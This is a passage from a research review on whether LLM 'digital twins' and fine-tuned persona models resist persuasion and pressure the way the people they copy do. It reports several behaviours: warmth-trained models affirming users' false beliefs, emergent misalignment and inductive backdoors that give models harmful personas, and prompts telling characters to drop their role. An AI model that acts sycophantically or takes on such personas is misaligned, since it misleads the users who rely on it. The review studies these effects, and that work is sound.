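Psychologists regard extremity as one sign of a strong attitude, and expect people with extreme attitudes to be harder to move. Peng and colleagues tested this in an analysis they had not preregistered, using how far each first rating was from 50, the middle of the scale. For each extra point of distance, people moved 0.04 points less and twins moved 0.06 points more. For a first rating at either end of the scale, that amounts to about 2 points less movement for people and 3 points more for twins, compared with a first rating in the middle.

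A twin can therefore look firm on average and still lack its person's pattern of firmness. Suppose undecided people move 7 points and people at the ends of the scale move 5, while undecided twins move 1 point and twins at the ends move 4. These numbers are invented, but they fit the two slopes, and if views were spread evenly they would give averages of 6 for people and 2.5 for twins, close to the real ones. Undecided twins would then move 6 points less than undecided people, while twins at the ends would move only 1 point less than people there. The twins' overall firmness comes mainly from the undecided ones, and the twins with the strongest views move the most.

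Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may not reflect their people's metacognition, here meaning their sense of how sure they are. A person who gives a rating of 95 often holds it with a conviction that makes it hard to shift, and the twin may give the same rating without that conviction. They note that the twins' slope is what regression to the mean would produce, since a rating that is extreme partly by chance tends to be less extreme the next time.

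The human slope is less reliable than the contrast suggests. Peng and colleagues counted any movement by a person who started at exactly 50 as positive, because 50 favours neither side. If these people's second ratings differed from their first only by random noise with a standard deviation of 14.8 points, their average change would be zero, but their coded movement towards the other side would average nearly 12 points. If about 3 percent of participants started at 50 and everyone else's views were spread evenly along the scale, this alone would give a slope of about −0.04, even if people with strong views were no firmer than others.

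Noise has the opposite effect at the ends of the scale. Somebody who starts at 100 can only move down, which counts as yielding, so noise would make people with extreme views look easier to move. The true human slope could therefore be steeper than −0.04 or flat. Rerunning the analysis without the neutral respondents would help settle this. The difference in spread is more secure, since no plausible change in the coding would remove a sixfold gap.

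### Other reasons the twins may have moved less

The people and their twins got different instructions. The survey software could tell people which side to argue for, depending on their first rating. For technical reasons, the twins got a fixed text asking for an argument that "takes a different position from yours". A twin that rated basic income at 80 could satisfy this by arguing for a smaller payment or a trial scheme, which would challenge its view less than arguing against basic income would. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could explain why the twins moved less.

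Unlike the people they copied, each twin also received the whole survey in one prompt and gave all its answers in a single output, so the second question was already in its input when it generated the first rating. The general instructions were to remain consistent with the person's previous answers and traits. This referred to the earlier survey, but it may have discouraged the twin from changing its answer. In a conversation, the challenge would have arrived as a new message after the model had given its first rating.

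A twin and its person may also have started from different positions. If a person rates basic income at 70 and the twin rates it at 40, they write arguments for opposite sides. Twins misplaced people on related questions in another of the 19 studies, where they were more likely than people to agree that everyone should take care of themselves, but also more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. The researchers adjusted for the starting rating, which accounts for differences in distance along the scale but doesn't make arguing for one side the same task as arguing for the other.

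The person and the twin each wrote their own arguments, so they faced different ones even when they were on the same side. Peng and colleagues scored how similar these arguments were in meaning. A person's argument scored 0.19 against their own twin's and 0.18 against a randomly chosen twin's. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, so the twins had captured very little of what their people found compelling. A person who thinks of a strong objection has more reason to change position than a twin that has written a weak one. To compare their firmness, a tester would have to show both the same argument.

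Finally, no control group rated basic income twice without writing anything in between. People use sliders imprecisely, so part of their 6-point change may have come from rating it again. Noise equally likely to go in either direction would mostly cancel in the average, except among people at 50 or near the ends of the scale. If 10 percent of people had started at exactly 50, the coding could have added about 1.2 points to the human average but only 0.2 to the twins', whose ratings varied much less. That would explain roughly a third of the gap between them. A control group would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for this noise.

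### The correlation nobody reported

The most direct test of whether twins inherit firmness would be to correlate each person's change of rating with their twin's. Peng and colleagues don't report this correlation. They compare people as a group with twins as a group, which doesn't show whether the people who changed their ratings most had the twins that changed most. The data are public, and with 1,001 pairs, a correlation as small as 0.1 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

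A low correlation would be hard to interpret, though, because some of the variation in people's movement may be noise that no twin could predict. If only a quarter of that variation would recur when people repeated the exercise, even a twin that perfectly captured each person's lasting tendency could reach a correlation of only 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Researchers would need to repeat the test on the same people to find out the highest correlation a twin could reach.

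A person's response to one challenge on one subject is also weak evidence of how firm they are in general. Someone might move 20 points on basic income because they had never thought about it, and not at all on abortion or gun control. A correlation on this one question would reflect both people's firmness and their interest in the policy. Testing each person on ten subjects would begin to separate the two, and would also show whether firmness is a stable trait that a twin could learn.

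### Likes, reminders and other influences

The same panel provides evidence about gentler influences. In a study of news sharing, 300 people and their twins rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share each of 18 versions of news articles. The versions differed in headline, source, type of content, political lean and number of likes. Peng and colleagues estimated how much each participant's rating changed between that participant's least and most preferred options for each feature.

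The number of likes, which ranged from 20 to 2,000, moved people's ratings by 0.39 points and twins' by 0.99. This measure probably understates the difference because it ignores the direction of the change, so random variation in a person's ratings adds to it even if likes have no effect on that person. When direction is included, twins rated an article with 2,000 likes about 0.98 points higher than one with 20, while people rated it 0.12 points higher.

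Nobody in this study had taken a position first, so the study measures sensitivity to other people's opinions rather than yielding to pressure. It still shows that twins are not simply less responsive than people.

| Influence | Measure | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument for the other side | Movement on a 100-point scale | 6.17 | 2.80 |
| Imagining conflict, time pressure or pain | Change on a 7-point scale | 0.59 | 0.43 |
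| Choice of headline | Range on a 7-point scale | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Political lean of the article | Range on a 7-point scale | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Number of likes | Range on a 7-point scale | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Judging the accuracy of headlines first | Added preference for true news, 6-point scale | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The second row comes from another part of "Obedient Twins" and averages results that differed widely between situations. The twins reacted less than people to two social situations and more to a physical one. When the scenario was a hard puzzle with a time limit and people watching, people's combined score for anxiety and confidence changed by 1.21 points and the twins' by 0.62. With an unreliable teammate, people's score changed by 0.44 and the twins' by 0.10. With a sharp pain in the foot at bedtime, people's score changed by 0.12 and the twins' by 0.57.

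In the last row, 1,003 people and their twins rated how likely they were to share true and false entertainment headlines. Some of them had first judged whether two other headlines were accurate, an exercise that earlier research had found makes people favour true news. The exercise had no detectable effect on these people, but the researchers note that their twins responded as the earlier work would predict. A twin may therefore respond to some kinds of pressure the way people did in published studies, even when the person it copies doesn't.

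That explanation doesn't explain all the results. A default is a mild kind of pressure, since it takes effort to choose something else. Twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, a famous finding, but the people in this panel showed none. For green energy, where the default effect is also an established finding, only the people showed one.

Twins' own writing can affect their later answers. In a separate study, people and twins wrote about feeling grateful or about lacking control, and then rated their feelings. The exercise shifted the twins' ratings more than the people's. So the small movement on basic income can't just mean that what a twin writes has no effect on what it generates next. The results may differ because an essay on gratitude points directly to a high rating for gratitude, while an argument written on request doesn't have to reflect the view of the person the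 twin is imitating.

Intuition about a person is a poor guide to how that person's twin will react. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the effects of five of the experiments on the human respondents and on their twins. The true effect fell within the statistical margin of the group's predictions in all five experiments for the humans, but in only two for the twins.

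### Whether a questionnaire can measure a twin's firmness

Giving people and their twins a questionnaire about how easily others persuade them, then comparing the scores, would be much cheaper than staging arguments. This works only if the questions measure the same thing in both. Psychologists check a questionnaire by testing whether answers to its items are consistent with each other and whether its score predicts behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite earlier evidence that language models' answers to standard scales can fail such checks.

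The mega-study gives mixed results on whether answers are related to each other in the same way among twins as among people. A scale of consumer minimalism, the preference for owning few things, predicted which apartment interiors both people and twins liked. The two questions about the unreliable teammate, on managing conflict and trusting the team, had a correlation of 0.57 among people but only 0.36 among twins. For the questions about the puzzle, the correlation was higher among twins (0.60) than among people (0.42).

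Twins can also be unreliable judges of other twins' ideas. People who did well on a creativity test, which asks for ten words as different from each other as possible, also tended to have more creative ideas for a health app, with a correlation of 0.178. Among twins, the correlation was similar (0.207) when people judged the ideas, but zero when other twins did. A researcher who used a language model to score how firmly a twin had argued could face the same problem, and would need human judges to check some of the scores.

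The news study suggests that twins are particularly unreliable at reporting what influences them. They rated the number of likes as the least important feature in deciding what to share, at 2.19 out of 7, yet likes moved their ratings nearly as much as the headline did. People also misjudged themselves, rating the source's importance at 5.19 even though their ratings showed no reliable preference for trustworthy sources.

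A twin built from a person's self-description could inherit its errors. If someone who gives in easily reports standing their ground, the twin might repeat that claim when asked, but behave like neither the description nor the person when someone argues with it.

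## Fine-tuned models tested over long conversations or under pressure

The survey twins weren't fine-tuned, so their behaviour can't show how fine-tuning affects resistance to pressure. A few studies do fine-tune a model and then test it late in a long conversation, under pressure or on subjects outside its training. None of them compares how a person and that person's model respond to the same argument, though each covers part of such a test.

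### Speakers in civic meetings

Public meetings are a promising source of training data for firmness, because named people object to each other's plans and then have to vote. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) transcribed Zoom recordings of such meetings. Zoom highlights whoever is speaking and displays their name, so a program could track the same person across meetings. The data cover 10 hearings of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 32 meetings of a school board in Albemarle County, Virginia, and 80 sessions of the Waipā District Council in New Zealand. The transcripts total about 1.72 million words, spread very unevenly across speakers. The school board's chair accounts for 162,920 tokens and one of his colleagues for 4,798.

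Merrill and Srivastava fine-tuned three large open models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with a memory-saving version of LoRA. Each training example gives the model up to 1,024 tokens of the preceding discussion and one speaker's next turn to predict. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned models only for the speaker with the most data in each setting. This suggests that each speaker has a separate LoRA adapter, though they don't state this outright.

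GPT-5 tagged each turn in the training data with the action it performed, and the school board's tags include disagreeing, conceding a point after discussion and being persuaded. The tags agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5 percent of cases. In one version of the training, the tag comes before the words, so the model has to predict whether its speaker concedes before predicting what the speaker says. None of the study's measures counts concessions, but anyone could use the public data to check whether the model of a board member concedes after a disagreement about as often as the real member does.

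Merrill and Srivastava instead measured whether each model stays recognisable. They ran simulated meetings in which models played all the participants, working through an agenda and voting. A classifier trained on real turns then guessed who was supposed to be speaking in each simulated turn. They defined drift as the change in the classifier's accuracy between the first and last tenth of a meeting.

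Fine-tuning cut the average size of this drift from 0.128 to 0.080 and reduced it in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. If fine-tuning made no difference, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing reductions in at least 12 of 18 comparisons. The size of the largest improvements, which came from the court hearings, is therefore better evidence than the count. With prompting alone, the accuracy for GPT-OSS fell by 0.448 with tags and 0.383 without. After fine-tuning, it rose by 0.127 with tags and fell by 0.034 without.

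The fine-tuned models often became more recognisable as a meeting went on, the opposite of what one would expect if errors compounded. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this is because a simulated meeting starts with almost no dialogue and looks more like the training examples as the transcript grows. For a twin trained on conversations, the opening of an argument may therefore resemble its training data less than the middle does. A twin trained on essays would not benefit from a longer transcript in this way.

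Low drift can also be misleading, because a model that resembles nobody in particular from start to finish has no drift. When prompted with tags, Llama drifted by only 0.01, but the classifier attributed just 18 percent of its turns to the right speaker in groups of six to eight.

The study also had GPT-5 judge whether each simulated speaker's vote was consistent with that speaker's earlier arguments, which comes closer to measuring firmness.

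| Model | Right speaker, prompted | Right speaker, fine-tuned | Vote fits argument, prompted | Vote fits argument, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, with tags | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama, with tags | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, with tags | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS, no tags | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama, no tags | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, no tags | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

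Fine-tuning made the speakers easier to recognise in all six rows, but in four of them their votes became less consistent with their arguments. The voting scores are noisy, with standard errors of up to 0.2, and GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority of human judges only 71 percent of the time. The scores are still good enough to show that recognisability and voting consistency don't increase together, so a simulated board member can sound like the real person for a whole meeting and then vote against what it argued for.

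It is also unclear whether an inconsistent vote means that a model yielded to pressure. The models could see only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, or roughly 750 words, so a model may have voted inconsistently because its earlier argument was no longer in its input. Some real members presumably change their minds between the debate and the vote, and a faithful model should too, but the scores compare the models only with each other. None of the simulated colleagues had the task of changing anyone's mind.

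Fine-tuning taught the models a good deal about each speaker, but they still relied on the prompt to tell them whom to imitate. Removing the prompt entirely roughly halved the share of their turns that the classifier attributed to the right speaker, although removing only the statistical profile of the speaker's habits improved the match.

### Debaters who drift towards their weights

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on one named politician and then had an opponent argue with it. In the nearest experiment, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, 2024) staged debates between invented Republican and Democratic characters on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each character had a background story in its prompt. A third debater had only the instruction "You are an American", to show the model's default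 view. The debaters rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round. As in DuET-PD, these ratings were not added to the conversation.

With prompting alone, the partisans moved towards the default debater's position, mostly in the first round. The starting model's own leaning seems to have caused this, rather than pressure from an opponent. The partisans moved the same way when the default debater was absent. Republicans also became more moderate when paired with other Republicans, with nobody arguing for the other side, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other.

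If the Dennett model gives up its view of free will after three objections, it may simply have drifted back to what the starting model would say. This is another reason for any test of a twin to include a control conversation without objections.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then used fine-tuning to change the model's political leaning. They wrote 10 neutral questions about politics, had the model add 90 more, and collected 20 answers to each from a partisan character. Training a small Mistral model on these 2,000 answers took less than ten minutes. In later debates, the characters shifted toward the newly trained view, even though their prompts still gave them their original identities.

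This is encouraging for a twin of an essayist, because training only on answers to single questions, with no arguments, still changed the positions reached in debates. If fine-tuning on someone's essays shifts a model's default view in the same way, any drift during a long conversation would be towards the author's position. However, the partisan training answers were much more uniform than a real person's writing, and the models were small or are now old.

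The models' return to a trained view could also be mere stubbornness. Taubenfeld and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the arguments or compare the models with real Republicans and Democrats.

Work on parliamentary speech uses realistic material but no opponent. *ParliaBench* (2025) evaluated 27,560 generated speeches and found that models fine-tuned on parliamentary data scored better on measures of political authenticity and varied less across political contexts. The speeches are attributed to parties, and nobody interrupts or answers them, so the results bear on style and stated positions rather than resistance to pressure.

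### Teaching a model to sound warmer

Training can change how readily a model yields without teaching it any position. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer tone. The rewrites were meant to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned five models on them, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

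The warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. Their error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Accuracy was particularly affected when the user expressed sadness, while deference towards the model narrowed the gap.

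Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations:

- Fine-tuning might have damaged the models generally. But they did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on the knowledge test, and refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
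- Any change of tone might have had the same effect. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the condition, these models made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer than the originals.

The cold models are the most useful control for anyone building a twin because they show that fine-tuning on conversations doesn't by itself make a model give in more. Cold training left Qwen and GPT-4o close to where they started and slightly improved Llama-70B. This suggests that a twin trained on kind prose could become noticeably softer than its starting model, while one trained on blunt prose may not become much firmer.

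If someone writes affectionate letters and never changes their mind, almost every line would train a model to be warm, while only the few lines replying to pressure would show that the person holds firm. The fine-tuned model could end up yielding more than both the person and the starting model. A developer could check for this by rewriting the letters in a colder tone, fine-tuning a second model on them, and comparing how often each model gives way.

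A warm manner is hard to separate completely from agreement. The warm rewrites included more "validating language", which is close to agreeing, so the training may have taught a little more than tone. The study also doesn't test whether a model keeps its position during a conversation, because the user states the false belief in the first message, before the model has given an answer it could abandon. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish their training, which changes how an assistant communicates, from training a model to play a particular person. Nearly all their questions have factual answers. Giving models the same instructions to be warm in a prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

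Other training data make a model more likely to take sides. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless examples of persuasion. The original model typically gave balanced replies that acknowledged several views, while the trained one more often committed to a view and argued for it. Its rate of attempted persuasion rose from 59 to 72 percent on ordinary matters of opinion and from 23 to 59 percent on conspiracy theories. Nobody argued back in this study either, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep its position under pressure. In the experiment with one volunteer's messages, a model of the same family gave the noncommittal answer about big cities. Adding examples of the volunteer arguing for something might have prevented that, but it could also have made the twin argumentative on subjects the volunteer never cared about.

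### Characters told to stop

Even if training instils a character, a user might be able to talk the model out of it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 invented characters, including a sarcastic one, a remorseful one and one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model answered a set of prompts in line with these statements, and they trained three small models to prefer its answers to their own.

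Each small model then wrote 10,000 self-descriptions and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, all in character, and was trained further on the results. Maiya and colleagues call this introspection. The closest equivalent for a real person would be a large set of memoirs and self-portraits, although the model can generate any number of these and nobody checks them against the events of a real life.

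In the first test, every prompt ended with one of eight instructions telling the model to stop playing a character, for instance by ignoring any role-play and answering as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Characters created with a prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Those created by adjusting the model's internal activity held up well in two of the models but poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned characters were the most robust on average.

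In a second test, the original assistant model answered the first question out of character, and the fine-tuned model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". Models trained only on the larger model's answers scored between 0.66 and 0.84, where 1 means that the classifier identified every character correctly. With the introspective data added, the scores rose to between 0.86 and 0.95. This is relevant to the argument about compounding error because these models usually recovered from one out-of-character reply. However, the user's request was friendly and gave them no reason to persist in the error.

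The same two tests would be misleading as measures of firmness. One of the 11 characters is sycophantic and always agrees with the user. The better a model keeps that character, the more reliably it will abandon any opinion a user disputes, and the classifier will still give it the top score. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes manner more than content.

They also found that training can override some differences between starting models. They ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the same loving character. This is more encouraging for twins than Huang and Cai's finding that models with the same base but different assistant training give way on different questions. But the traits were single words such as "supportive" or "pedantic",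 and two equally supportive models may still concede different points.

Character training can also change a model in unintended ways. *Side Effects of Character Training* looked for such changes by testing each of a set of trained models against the written principles of all the others. Most had taken on the traits they were trained for. A model fine-tuned on one person's writing needs the same kind of check, since training on that person's politics might alter how it responds to an argument about food.

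### Known figures and people the model barely knows

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, none of which identifies him on its own. The model took on his identity and expressed views that the training data never mentioned. According to the theory that a model infers a whole character from its training text, this happened because Hitler was the best explanation for all the details together.

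This is a reason for optimism about a twin of a famous author, and the earlier example of two authors with identical essays left it out. A model already trained on Dennett's debates, his critics' complaints and other people's accounts of him may have learned something about how he argued. Fine-tuning on his essays could bring out what it learned, including his firmness, even if no essay shows him under pressure. The two hypothetical authors would then get different twins, provided that the starting model had been trained on text about both and the fine-tuning text revealed which of them it came from.

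The model has presumably never read anything about the volunteer whose messages Guo and colleagues used, so fine-tuning can't draw on existing knowledge of that person's character. Details about the volunteer's job, home town and taste in films could at most point to a type of person. As with the survey twins given only demographic facts, that would give the model little information about how the volunteer differs from similar people.

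Research on harmful fine-tuning supports the idea that training draws on what is already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that became broadly harmful after training on bad advice. Before fine-tuning, the researchers found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that several unrelated kinds of bad behaviour shared. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced harmful answers on unrelated questions from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding activity along the shared directions to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4 percent of its answers harmful.

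If the same mechanism works for individuals, a model fine-tuned on an obscure person's writing could pick up a trait such as stubbornness, because the model already has a general representation of it. The data would have to supply the particular pattern of that person's stubbornness, such as being firm with colleagues and soft with family. This extrapolates from one model and one very broad trait. Blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so the general character and the specific lesson could not be cleanly separated.

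*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and coherent, as well as shifting the assistant's own character. The paper tests this by having models answer questionnaires as a range of people before and after training, with harmless fine-tuning as a control. Whether training heavily on one ordinary person has any such effect is unknown, but a twin with a less coherent character would be unlikely to behave steadily in an argument.

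A direct test of the limits would be simple to design. Researchers could fine-tune separate models on the same number of facts about a world-famous person, a minor author and a private volunteer, then ask each model for views the facts don't mention. They could ask the living subjects the same questions, and argue with both the models and the subjects. Betley and colleagues' result concerns the views a model expresses when asked, and leaves open whether an inferred character would defend them.

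### Six kinds of social influence

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduces PERSIST, a benchmark that applies more varied pressure than any of these studies. It tests whether an assistant remembers its user's preferences under that pressure, and the model has no preferences of its own to maintain.

Each conversation lasts about 13 turns. The first three or so establish the user's preferences, the next four introduce passing moods and partial hints, and the last six challenge a preference through one of six kinds of influence: authority, conformity, emotional appeal, urgency, reciprocity or the relationship between the speakers. Suppose a user has asked for blunt feedback and later mentions that a famous teacher recommends praise. The model should stay blunt unless the user has changed their mind.

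Zhang and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, CORE, on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When the evidence was ambiguous or conflicting, the model with ordinary fine-tuning treated new information as a lasting change without good grounds 31.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for CORE. When the evidence was reliable, the ordinary model ended up with the right preference 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for CORE. The researchers had to infer the ordinary model's decisions from its replies, since only CORE records them explicitly.

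CORE separates detecting a piece of evidence from acting on it. The model first accepts the evidence, waits for clarification or ignores it. If it accepts the evidence, a gate g between 0 and 1 controls how much its belief changes. After each turn, M becomes M + gX, where M is the log odds of the established preference against a rival one and X is the strength of the new evidence, negative if it favours the rival.

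Under the formula, repeated weak pressure can weaken a belief. If the model starts 95 percent sure, M is about 2.94. Ten unsupported hints of strength −0.3 with the gate fully open lower M to −0.06, which leaves the model 49 percent sure. With a gate of 0.2, the same hints leave the model 91 percent sure. Keeping the gate shut would avoid the problem but also stop the model from learning that the user had changed. In a separate test, CORE accepted an explicit and lasting change of preference immediately and waited for confirmation of a tentative one.

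A person's firmness could also be described as a set of gates, one for each kind of pressure. Someone might almost never yield to repetition, sometimes yield to experts and readily yield to a friend in distress. CORE learns one general standard for what counts as good evidence, which is sensible for an assistant whose user is the authority on their own preferences. A twin would have to learn how its own person responds to each kind of pressure, including any unreasonable responses, from examples of that person being persuaded and refusing to be.

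### Where the studies agree and conflict

Almost all these studies support training over prompting for making behavior last. Fine-tuned speakers drifted less than prompted ones, fine-tuned characters persisted under instructions that made prompted ones break character, and debaters behaved according to their weights rather than their prompts. The unwanted effect of warmth was also stronger after training. Because the studies covered models of very different sizes and measured persistence in three different ways, their agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of one test.

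The findings conflict on whether a model must be trained on arguments to behave differently in one. Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the course of debates by fine-tuning only on answers to single questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues changed how often models accept false beliefs by fine-tuning only for a change of tone. In PERSIST, however, ordinary fine-tuning left a model easy to mislead, and the improvement came from training it explicitly on when to update.

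Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The debaters only had to favor one side, which a model can learn from repeated statements of a view. PERSIST and DuET-PD both require a model to distinguish good reasons for changing its position from bad ones, and on DuET-PD, training on examples of both resisting and conceding helped. A person's essays state their views many times but usually show little of how they decide whether an argument should change their mind. If so, a twin trained on essays could keep returning to its author's conclusions in a long conversation and still concede to bad arguments along the way.

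The studies also differ in how much the kind of pressure mattered. CORE's scores in PERSIST ranged only from 78.6 to 82.9 across the six kinds of influence, and the best rival method's from 67.6 to 70.5. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap in errors between warm and original models to 11.9 points, while deference narrowed it to 5.24. Huang and Zhang's results were similarly uneven. PERSIST's results may look more uniform because its conversations follow a common template, or because a preference about feedback is easier to protect than a disputed fact. The uneven results are the safer guide for a twin, since most people don't resist an expert, a deadline and an upset friend equally well.
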